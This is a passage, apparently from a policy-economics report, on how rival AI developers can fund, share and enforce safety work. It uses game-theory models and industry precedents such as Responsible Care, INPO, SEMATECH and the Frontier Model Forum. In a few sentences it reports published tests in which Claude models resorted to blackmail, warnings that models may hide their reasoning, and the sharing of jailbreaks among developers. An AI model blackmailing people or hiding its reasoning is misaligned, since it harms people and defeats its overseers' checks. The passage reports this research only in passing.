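Excluding developers that don't join also carries a safety risk, because they may be the ones whose models most need testing. Letting one more developer use a finished test adds almost no expense. Clubs, which share their work only with members, are suitable for information that is useful but not essential to preventing accidents.

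A third remedy is *matching*, in which a developer promises to raise its own effort whenever another does. Suppose two developers each value a unit of safety at 3. Without matching, each chooses an effort level of 3. If each promises to match every unit the other adds, one extra unit of effort brings two units of safety, worth 6 to each developer. Both then raise their effort to 6, which is the efficient level.

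Matching is riskier between unequal developers. If Developers A, B and C all promise to match one another without limit, Developer A will push everyone's effort to 9, and Developer C will lose 13.5 overall. A developer with a small stake should insist on a cap or refuse to sign. The promise also has to come before the decision it is meant to influence. When OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had given them, Anthropic had already made its decision. The pledge may encourage Anthropic to expect the same next time, but a promise made in advance would have been a stronger incentive.

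Courts can help where efforts follow the weakest-link rule. Varian shows that making everyone pay for all failures does not generally produce the right effort under this rule. A *negligence rule* can do so by holding a party liable only if it took less than a set level of care. The set level also gives the parties one of the many equilibria to aim for.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

A developer may refuse to contribute because it hopes to free-ride. One that is willing to pay may still refuse because it fears that others won't and its money will be wasted. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains why these two problems need different remedies.

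Under an *assurance contract*, each developer pledges money, and the pledges take effect only if they cover the cost. Otherwise everyone gets a refund, so no developer has to fear that its money will be wasted. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) shows that this can be enough to produce an efficient result without a central authority. In the paper's simplest model, the good is either provided in full or not at all, and every developer knows what it is worth to the others. If the test environment is worth more to the developers together than it costs, they pledge exactly enough to build it, and no developer pays more than its own benefit.

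Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, because a pledge from one developer alone changes nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such outcomes by assuming that people avoid choices that can never help them and allow for a small chance that others will act unexpectedly. A developer that pledges pays nothing if the project fails, so even a slight chance that its pledge will decide whether the project goes ahead is a reason to make it. Developers that seriously doubt one another, or that must spend time and legal fees before signing, may not reason this way.

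Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* addresses such doubts by having a sponsor promise a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. In the example, all three developers must sign, and Developer B must pay 1.5 for an environment worth 2 to it. The table shows Developer B's gains with a bonus of 0.2.

| What Developers A and C do | B stays out | B pays, no refund | B signs, with a refund | B signs, with a refund and a bonus |
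|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one stays out | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the bonus, Developer B does better by signing, no matter what it expects the others to do. The same is true of the others, so all sign and the sponsor never pays the bonus. The sponsor can make a profit, because the environment costs 4.5 to build and is worth 6 to the developers. Tabarrok expects competition between sponsors to bring the price down to the cost.

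If the sponsor needs only some of the signatures, the others can free-ride again, although in Tabarrok's model enough still sign for the project to go ahead. If the sponsor can keep non-signers from using the result, everyone has reason to sign, no matter how many signatures the sponsor needs.

The bonus works less well when the sponsor doesn't know what the project is worth to each party. The sponsor may set a fee that one developer refuses, and then owe the others a bonus. Tabarrok examined a case in which each party's value is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce, so providing it is always worthwhile. With many parties, the contract that earns the sponsor the most still fails about half the time.

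Conditional pledges also depend on the project being lumpy, meaning that it comes only in discrete sizes. If a developer can cut its pledge slightly and lose only a little safety, it will. Bagnoli and Lipman had to use several rounds of contributions for goods that come in more than one size, because a single round did not guarantee efficiency. A common test environment or an incident database is lumpy enough for a pledge, but general care in testing is not.

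A promise to hold back is harder still. If three developers agree to delay a release and one breaks its word a month later, the other two cannot recover the month they lost.

### When the other contributors are competitors

The analysis so far assumes that each developer cares only about its own benefit from safety, but competitors also care about what their rivals gain. A shared method may make a rival's product more reliable and win it customers. But a serious accident at a rival can damage trust in the whole industry or lead to rules that bind everyone, so a developer may also benefit when its rivals become safer.

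The two effects can greatly change how much developers contribute. In the case where efforts add up, suppose a developer loses half a unit for every unit its rivals gain from its work. Each unit of Developer A's work is worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other two combined, so its net value to A falls from 3 to 1.5. Developers B and C get no net benefit from their own work, so they stop contributing. If a developer instead gains half a unit for every unit its rivals gain, all three work harder than with neither effect.

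| What a rival's gain means to a developer | Developer A's effort | Developer B's effort | Developer C's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| A loss of half as much | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A gain of half as much | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 12 |

In the second row, Developers B and C may still do safety work that they can keep to themselves.

Which effect is larger depends on the work. Suppose a developer has a method that would lower a rival's chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and such an accident would cost the developer 100. Sharing the method is then worth 2 to the developer. If sharing would also cost it 3 in lost business, it would lose 1 overall, so it will keep the method secret even if the method is worth 5 to the rival. The two could agree on a price between 1 and 5, but the rival cannot judge the method before seeing it and may not need to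 pay afterwards.

By this reasoning, developers would share warnings of dangerous faults more readily than techniques that make models dependable in everyday use, because the warnings mostly prevent accidents, while the techniques also attract customers.

### Do developers withhold safety research?

Developers leave some safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Both accounts are more than a year old, and the Financial Times report concerns research in general rather than safety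 research specifically.

The argument that AI developers withhold safety research for commercial reasons rests mainly on their motives. Business customers want reliable models, so a technique that prevents failures is worth more to a developer while rivals lack it. Research that reveals a problem can also bring bad publicity and attract regulators. Anthropic had hostile press coverage in 2025 after publishing tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, and a developer that kept similar results private would have avoided it. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that self-driving car companies had a similar motive, keeping crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

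Developers may also have more innocent reasons for leaving safety findings unpublished. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many results are too small to justify it. Some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, would help attackers. But developers also gain from publishing, which attracts researchers and builds their reputation. Anthropic published its work on training models to follow written principles, and OpenAI has warned publicly that models may learn to hide their reasoning.

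A further objection is that developers may have little commercial motive to keep some safety methods secret. A customer has good reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but very little reason to pay for a lower risk of a global catastrophe, because that risk falls on everyone, whichever developer the customer chooses. A developer therefore gains little advantage from owning a method that prevents only catastrophes, and loses little by giving it away. If this is right, commercial secrecy mainly affects methods that prevent both catastrophes and ordinary failures.

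The safety work that developers can separate from capabilities may still include much of the important work. Blomquist and colleagues place monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms in this group. They consider alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable models much harder to separate. This second group has the most commercial value and is also the most dangerous to spread, so a developer can cite the danger as its reason for secrecy even if its real motive is commercial.

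Public evidence shows that developers keep some work secret but gives little indication of why. A useful test would compare how often developers publish work that helps their customers with how often they publish equally important work that does not. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know what remains unpublished.

Secrecy wastes effort when several teams solve the same problem, and it leaves some developers without protections that already exist. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the parts of a discovery that matter for safety and hold back sensitive technical details. Sharing only among developers might also be easier to approve than full publication because it carries less risk of bad publicity, but outside researchers would not get the information. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that simply treating safety research as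 common property could backfire, because a company that must pay for its research and give away the results has less reason to do it.

### Norms that spread by imitation

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) used a formal model to study when people working on AI will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. By 2019, at least 84 documents had set out such principles, most with no means of enforcing them.

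In the model, 100 people work in groups of equal size. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a norm, at a cost *c*, or ignores it. Unless enough members of a group follow the norm, everyone in that group loses a fraction *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. People sometimes compare themselves with a randomly chosen person and tend to copy that person if he or she is doing better. They also occasionally change what they do at random.

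A member's choice affects the outcome only if the group is exactly one follower short. Following the norm therefore pays, on average, when

probability of being the deciding member × *rm* > *c*.

Suppose a group needs half its members to follow the norm, half of all people do so, the expected loss *rm* is 0.5 and the cost of following the norm is 0.1. In a group of three, a member decides the outcome half the time, so following the norm is worth 0.25, well above its cost. In a group of 20, a member decides the outcome only about 18% of the time, so following the norm is worth about 0.09, less than its cost. LaCroix and Mohseni show more generally that following the norm becomes more attractive as groups get smaller, costs fall and the expected loss grows.

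They conclude that agreements should start in small groups, keep costs low and avoid combining many demands in one document. They also recommend accurate estimates of the danger, since people respond to the risk they perceive. They apply these lessons to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting, and suggest giving its member states considerable freedom in how they carry it out.

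The small number of leading developers is encouraging on this account. But the advantage of small groups depends on the model's assumption that a group's failure harms only its own members. An accident at one AI developer could harm people everywhere, and dividing the developers into smaller groups would not contain the harm. The model also assumes that everyone who claims to follow a norm really does. LaCroix and Mohseni ran simulations without data on AI researchers and describe their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence.

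### A matchmaker that funds safety research

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes funding the public good from deals that rivals make for private profit. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most things people can. A Pigouvian tax charges a party for the harm it causes others.

The proposal builds on a model of the race by Tan (2025), with a leader that deploys its system first and a follower. Let *V* be the value of the system, *S* the follower's share of it, *I* the leader's investment and *π* the probability that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both developers lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

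leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from an accident is the same for the leader and the follower, so it gives neither developer a reason to let the other go first. Each prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], but leading has a positive expected payoff only once *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Between these two values, which Tan calls the "Suicide Region", developers race even though the winner's expected payoff is negative. With an investment (*I*) of 1, a follower's share (*S*) of 20%, a possible loss (*D*) of 10 and an 80% chance of safety (*π*), the region runs from about 2.1 to 4.7. It disappears if the chance of safety rises to about 97%.

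Kapelko wants to raise that chance by funding alignment research through a matchmaker, which would pair developers that could profit from sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on research. Developers would join voluntarily because the matchmaker would save them the trouble of finding compatible partners, negotiating and checking compliance. Access to its deals would be the selective incentive to contribute to the public good, safety research. The fees would also cover the matchmaker's running costs, although Kapelko allows for start-up grants.

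For the matchmaker to work, its fee must be lower than both the cost of arranging a deal directly and the profit from the deal. The fee must also equal the expected damage from the faster progress that the deal causes, because sharing resources brings dangerous systems closer. Future deals must also be valuable enough that developers who have met through the matchmaker keep using it instead of dealing with each other directly.

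Kapelko proves that, under these and some technical assumptions, steady deals close the dangerous range in a finite time. If safety research starts from a low level, the time needed falls only with the square root of the number of deals, so halving the time takes four times as many deals. A developer could enter the range before it closes, so Kapelko argues for starting before capabilities advance much further.

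The most important result depends on *ρ*, the extent to which the funded safety research also improves capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above a critical value of *ρ*, the fund speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and no number of extra deals can make up for that. In a stricter version of the model, expanding the scheme without limit eventually does harm whenever *ρ* is above 0. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure *ρ* for each project and reject those where it is too high. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure it for some kinds of research, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

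Two of the conditions may also conflict. If the possible damage is very large, the fee needed to cover it may exceed the profit from any deal. Developers would then make no deals through the matchmaker, leaving it no money for research. Kapelko assumes that profits are far larger than any reasonable fee, but gives no data for this and notes that there is no accepted estimate of the damage. A matchmaker that set its fee too low would attract many deals and make the race more dangerous.

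## Keeping members in and honest: repeated dealing, penalties and exit

Kapelko's matchmaker works only if developers keep using it when they could deal with each other directly. Most agreements among rivals also depend on goodwill. Developers that promise each other careful testing can rarely enforce that promise in court, because carelessness is hard to prove and competition law limits what rivals may agree to. A member can leave or quietly do less than it promised, so the agreement lasts only if each member expects to lose more than it gains by doing either.

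### When the future outweighs the gain from cheating

A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value future dealings. Let *T* be the temptation, which is the one-off gain from cheating. Let *S* be the amount by which each round of cooperation leaves a party better off than it would be if the agreement had collapsed. The party gives the next round a weight of *δ*, between 0 and 1, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If cheating ends cooperation for good, it costs the party *δS* in the next round, *δ*²*S* in the round after that, and so on. These losses add up to *δS*/(1 − *δ*), so the party keeps its word when

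*T* ≤ *δS*/(1 − *δ*).

In the earlier example where a safe test was worth 1.5 to each of three rival developers, each earned 0.5 if all were careful, 0.19 if none was, and 0.75 if it alone was careless. A developer therefore gains 0.25 in one round by being the only careless one, while each round of cooperation is worth 0.31 more to it than a round in which nobody is careful. If the three run such tests regularly, and all of them permanently stop being careful after any breach, each has reason to stay careful as long as *δ* is at least 0.44. At a *δ* of 0.9, future cooperation is worth about 2.8 to each developer, 11 times the gain from cheating.

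The same condition limits what a developer can promise a contractor. Suppose no court can judge whether a network barrier is sound, so the contractor must rely on the developer's promise to pay a bonus of 2. If each job is worth 0.5 more to the two of them combined than parting ways, the developer can credibly promise 2 when *δ* is 0.8, but only about 1.17 when *δ* is 0.7. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the limit depends on the relationship's combined value to both parties, because a fixed fee can shift that value to whichever of them has more reason to cheat. Halac (2012) asks what happens if the parties do not both know this value. A contractor that doesn't know how much a developer needs the relationship can't tell how large a promise to believe.

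### A last round, a runaway leader and hidden breaches

If the developers all know which test will be their last, they will be careless in it because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have nothing to lose in the test before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier test. An uncertain end does less damage, but it lowers *δ*. A developer that gives the next test a weight of 0.95 if it happens, but sees a 60% chance that it won't, has a *δ* of 0.38, which is too low to keep developers careful in the example.

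Developers that expect someone to win the AI race soon will therefore find it hard to trust one another. Askell and colleagues think the case for such an end point is speculative. They suggest AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would give them more future cooperation to protect.

A developer that pulls far ahead can also break the agreement. Suppose careless testing would let it release a model early and earn an extra 1. Its temptation rises to 1.25, and it needs a *δ* of at least 0.8 to stay careful. If it would also earn 0.4 per round after cooperation collapsed, it needs at least 0.93. Nothing has changed for the other two, but they can't keep the agreement going without the leader. They could pay it to stay careful if they have enough to gain. But research that Askell and colleagues cite suggests that a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason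 to trade safety for speed.

All of these calculations assume that the others notice a breach at once. If they catch a careless developer with probability *p* in each round, it can go on cheating until they do, and the condition becomes

*T* ≤ *pδS*/(1 − *δ*).

With a temptation of 0.25 and a *δ* of 0.9, the others must catch at least 9% of breaches. For the leader, with a temptation of 1.25, they must catch at least 44%. In the earlier example, one contributor's carelessness caused a visible accident only once in 200 tests, so developers that watch only for accidents would catch too few breaches to keep each other careful, while a modest inspection programme could catch enough.

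Inspectors also make mistakes, so an agreement that ends permanently at the first accusation will eventually punish a careful developer. Suspending cooperation for a few rounds does less harm when the accusation is false, but it also deters cheating less.

### Contractors who discipline one another

Contractors that work together repeatedly can keep each other careful, which lets their client pay them less. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) found that the best scheme for such agents uses fairly weak incentives tied to the group's result, as many real work teams do.

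Consider again the three firms that secure a test environment. In a single test, each needs a bonus of 2 to be careful when the others are. If they can see one another's work and expect to run many tests together, a firm that is careless today will have careless partners tomorrow. The bonus each firm needs falls to

1/(0.5 + 0.375*δ*),

which is 1.19 at a *δ* of 0.9. As *δ* approaches 1, the bonus approaches 1.14, the same as with binding agreements among the firms, but here the firms don't need a court.

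The drawback is that the firms punish carelessness with more carelessness. When a sewing team does this, the employer loses some output, but in safety work it means running tests in an environment that is probably unsafe. The rival developers in the previous example use the same threat, and carrying it out would harm outsiders. Contributors to safety work should therefore look for punishments that don't damage the work, such as withholding money, early findings or a vote.

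### Why large coalitions lose members

Most economic research on members leaving agreements concerns environmental treaties, because no court can force a country to keep one. Scott Barrett works through a simple model in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). With numbers chosen for simplicity, ten identical players each gain 1 from every unit of total effort, and an effort of *q* costs the player who makes it *q*²/2. Without an agreement, each player chooses an effort of 1 and gets a net benefit of 9.5.

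In a coalition of *k* members, each member chooses an effort of *k*, which is best for the members together, while each outsider stays at 1. A member receives 10 − *k* + *k*²/2, and an outsider receives 9.5 − *k* + *k*².

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
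| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

No coalition of more than three is stable, and the third member is only just willing to stay. A coalition of three raises the combined payoff of all ten players from 95 to 143, but full cooperation would raise it to 500.

When a player leaves, the remaining members reduce their efforts because fewer members benefit, but this punishment is too small to deter leaving. If one of ten members leaves, the other nine each cut their effort from 10 to 9, and total effort falls from 100 to 82. The player that left loses 18 in benefits but saves 49.5 by making less effort.

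The number three comes from these particular benefits and costs. With other forms of the model, Barrett finds stable coalitions of anything from no players to all of them, though large coalitions tend to form only when cooperation adds little. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to sustain cooperation on some problems and 200 are few enough on others. The planned AI standards body also has three founders, and Meta has shown no wish to join it. However, the developers are far from equal, and the coincidence is not evidence for the model.

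Repeated dealing deters cheating only if the cheat expects the others to carry out the punishment. Suppose all ten cooperate and one cuts its effort to 1. It gains 40.5 in that round, and if cooperation then ends, it loses 40.5 in every later round, so a *δ* of 1/2 is enough to deter it. But ending cooperation would leave the other nine with 9.5 each, when they could carry on without the cheat and receive 41.5 each, so the cheat has good reason to doubt that they would do it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore allows only punishments that the players would not want to cancel once someone has cheated, and finds that agreements among many countries again achieve little.

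The three developers that secure one test environment can more believably threaten to stop being careful if one of them cheats. The other two would each lose 0.25 if they stayed careful, so they would have no reason to do so. They might still forgive the cheater, since all three would gain from cooperating again.

### Exit penalties, entry thresholds and members' benefits

A penalty of more than 31.5 for leaving would keep all ten players in the club. Members could pay a deposit on joining and forfeit it if they leave. But a player that never joins pays no deposit, and it receives 81.5 if deposits keep the other nine in. A club can penalise only its own members, so only a government can penalise players that stay out.

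An *entry threshold*, the number of players that must sign before the agreement takes effect, discourages players from staying out. If all ten must sign, any player that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so all of them sign. This works only if the players believe the rule will be kept, but once nine have signed and the tenth has refused, the nine would do better to drop the threshold and go ahead. A threshold of seven is less demanding, since each of the seven knows that the agreement fails without it. However, the three outsiders then receive 51.5 each and the members only 27.5, so players may wait a long time for others to sign.

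Benefits that only members receive can keep members from leaving, as a penalty can, and they also give outsiders a reason to join. A benefit worth 31.5 to each member would keep all ten in. The members could instead withhold part of their work from outsiders. If an outsider received no more than about 61% of the benefit of the members' efforts, none of the ten would gain by leaving.

Real treaties have 25 members on average, far more than the basic model predicts, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is Harstad's own model, in which countries agree on emissions but not on investment in green technology. They invest little under a short agreement, because whoever has the most technology will have to make the largest cuts in the next one. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they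 wait for it. Investment then falls, which also hurts the country that stayed out. Harstad concludes that members should settle the length of an agreement only after they know who has joined. Developers could do the same by renewing their agreement each year until an important rival signs. That would put pressure on the rival only if it lost something from the short agreements.

### A model of safety pledges backed by sanctions

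*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when AI developers can choose whether to make a pledge that others will enforce. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work is *s* times as fast but may end in a disaster that loses the developer its winnings. Developers in a population of 100 tend to copy those that do better.

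When the prize far outweighs earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If *s* is 1.5, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when that probability is below 1 − 1/*s*, or one third. But developers learn to be unsafe when it is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival. Between one third and about 78%, they race unsafely even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

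In this model, punishing unsafe work effectively also suppresses risks that are worth taking, while weak punishment leaves much of the unsafe racing in place. Han and colleagues therefore let developers pledge to work safely, with sanctions only for those that break the pledge. A sanction slows the developer that cheated and may also slow a rival that imposes it, but an outside institution can impose it without taking part in the race.

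When developers can pledge to work safely, those that openly decline dominate if the risk is low. In the lower part of the range of risk where racing hurts everyone, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. They work safely only with partners that have also pledged, so a developer that doesn't pledge can't exploit their caution. If punishing hurts the punisher too much relative to the harm it does to the cheat, some developers pledge and cheat anyway.

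The model assumes that everyone can see unsafe work once it has happened, which removes much of the difficulty of real safety agreements. It also counts only the developers' own payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so some risks that are "worth taking" in the model might be unacceptable to the public. The results come from calculations, not data on AI companies. They still give a reason to let developers decline a pledge openly, since outsiders then know which ones have made no promise.

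### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no sanctions. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

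*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the rules of Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's program. About 180 member companies had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for instance, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on each other.

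King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. Members might improve even without penalties, because their chief executives would be embarrassed to fall behind, their values might change, and they could learn from one another at the association's many meetings. Alternatively, companies with poor records might join so that the other members' good reputation would hide those records. Membership would then make it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

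The results favour the second prediction. In one of King and Lenox's statistical models, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members, and in another there was no significant difference. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that one can conclude much from these figures, because the data on production changes were poor. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

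Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Firms chose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The study therefore used the circumstances of a firm's other plants to predict membership. Strict local rules at a firm's New Jersey plant, for example, might make the firm more willing to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits.

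In the raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants from 1990 to 2000, and by 2.6% a year at other plants. Members' advantage disappeared once the study compared similar plants and corrected for the choice to join. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised this measure by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant reduced it in a year. A trade association that published only the raw figures could have presented the programme as a success.

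In 2002 the programme replaced its codes with a management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The studies cover only the earlier version.

### Nuclear operators: peers, insurers and a regulator

American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant roughly every two years. The ratings are confidential, but the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could threaten all of them.

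A poor rating also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A higher premium is a more believable threat than expulsion, since an industry body that expels a dangerous operator loses its influence over the plant most likely to harm the rest. American law adds to the operators' shared interest in safety by requiring all reactor operators to contribute to the damages if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's own insurance covers.

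The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up the institute. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Having only two disclosures is consistent with an effective threat, since such a threat rarely has to be carried out.

It is harder to measure how much safety the institute has added. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm typically joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparable group of non-members. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO is a good example of how to combine inspection with penalties, but no study can isolate its effect as clearly as the studies of Responsible Care did for that programme.

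### SEMATECH: dues, shared research and departures

In 1987, 14 American chip makers formed the research consortium SEMATECH to catch up with Japanese competitors. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The members were wary of sharing manufacturing secrets, and the consortium soon concentrated on helping the companies that supplied their equipment.

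Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending by members of the SEMATECH consortium with that of other chip makers in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996). They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year. The fall suggests that members shared results and stopped duplicating one another's work. Their total spending should have risen if the consortium had mainly made them pay for research that each would otherwise have left to the others.

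For a safety consortium, a similar fall would be harder to interpret, because members might be avoiding duplication or leaving the work to each other. A company has commercial reasons to notice when its chips stop improving, but it may not notice weaker safety work until something goes wrong.

SEMATECH asked its members for money, and anyone can check whether a member has paid, so it avoided the problem of hidden effort. It had still lost three of its 14 founders by 1993. The consortium survived, and its members later decided to continue without federal money.

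### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2002 | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | A few dozen | About 180 | A handful |
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Who checks the work | Peers and the regulator | Each company itself | Outside evaluators at some developers |
| Penalty for poor work | Higher premiums, possible shutdown | Expulsion, never used | Mainly bad publicity |
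| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Very strong |

AI developers are few enough to watch one another, and they share an interest in avoiding accidents. Embedded evaluators also give Anthropic and OpenAI a form of outside inspection that Responsible Care lacked. But each company negotiated its own terms, and the evaluators report on one developer at a time. Rivals can use those reports to check whether a developer kept its promise only if the evaluators publish enough detail or are allowed to share it with them confidentially.

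Penalties are the largest gap. AI developers have no counterpart to the nuclear operators' mutual insurer or to a regulator that licenses every plant. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could give other developers evidence of a breach, but the audit rules do not make a developer pay more after a poor result, as an insurer can by raising premiums. Developers could set deposits or fees that depend on inspection results themselves, if competition law allows it.

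Competition also makes the nuclear example less encouraging. When American utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. Utilities could also expect their reactors and INPO to operate for decades. AI developers test new models every few months, which gives them many chances to reward and punish each other, but a developer that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to care about later rewards or penalties.

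## How AI developers' joint bodies divide costs, benefits and control

Since 2023, AI developers have built several arrangements for joint safety work: a members' forum, research funds, tests of one another's models, public pledges and plans for a standards authority. To compare them, it helps to ask who pays, who benefits, whom the arrangement can exclude, who checks the work, and what happens to a member that does too little. There is little public information on the last question.

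### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps members share information. Members fund it through fees of undisclosed size, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director. Because the companies that pay for the Forum also control it, it probably does work that is useful to them but is unlikely to criticise them in public.

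To join the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, a developer had to show that it could build or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The Forum defines these as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can trail the leaders and still qualify. A developer also had to publish guidelines for handling serious risks, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and promise to take part in the Forum's activities and fund it for at least three years.

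Such conditions may keep out companies that could have used Responsible Care to hide a poor record. But they concern whether a developer has a review process, and a company can have one that never stops a release. The promise of three years' funding works somewhat like a deposit, because a member that loses interest after one year still owes two more, but it doesn't oblige the member to share any findings.

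In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Only members take part. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A company may use a jailbreak that a rival has shared to strengthen its safeguards, but not to improve its product in other ways. This rule should make competitors more willing to share, although a breach would be hard to prove.

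Such an exchange can last without fines. Suppose each of the six members finds one new jailbreak every quarter. Writing it up for the others costs 1, and the write-up is worth 0.5 to each of the five that receive it. If everyone shares, each member receives 2.5 and spends 1, so it is 1.5 better off each quarter. A member that only listens is 2.5 better off each quarter until the others drop it, and they lose nothing by doing so because it gives them nothing. If they notice at once, sharing is worthwhile for any member that values the next quarter at least 0.4 times as much as the current one (*δ* ≥ 0.4).

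The others may not notice a deliberate silence, because the member might have found nothing that quarter. At a *δ* of 0.9, they need to recognise only about 7% of deliberate silences, which seems achievable. But if each finding also helps rivals win customers, so that a member loses 2 instead of 1 by sharing it, the others must recognise 44%, which is much harder.

Outsiders can't tell how well the Forum's information-sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safety and security. It gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether six members contribute or two contribute and four only listen. The Forum could publish the total number of exchanges without revealing their content, and tell each member privately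 how its own contribution compares with the average. Members may pad their counts, though, and the Forum's brief of May 2026 already warns that sharing too much can burden recipients with information of little value.

The Irregular incidents involved four of the six members, but an open connection in a contractor's test network doesn't fit well into the Forum's three categories. Those categories concern the models themselves. A fourth category for faults in shared test environments would cover it. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member developers, which would reduce the safety risk of excluding them.

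### Two funds for outside research

The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. It began with more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop tests of advanced models. Anthropic alone expects to invest $1 billion, about 100 times as much, in its work with Accenture. Research grants can achieve a lot with little money, but the comparison suggests that developers spend far more readily on their own work than on a shared fund.

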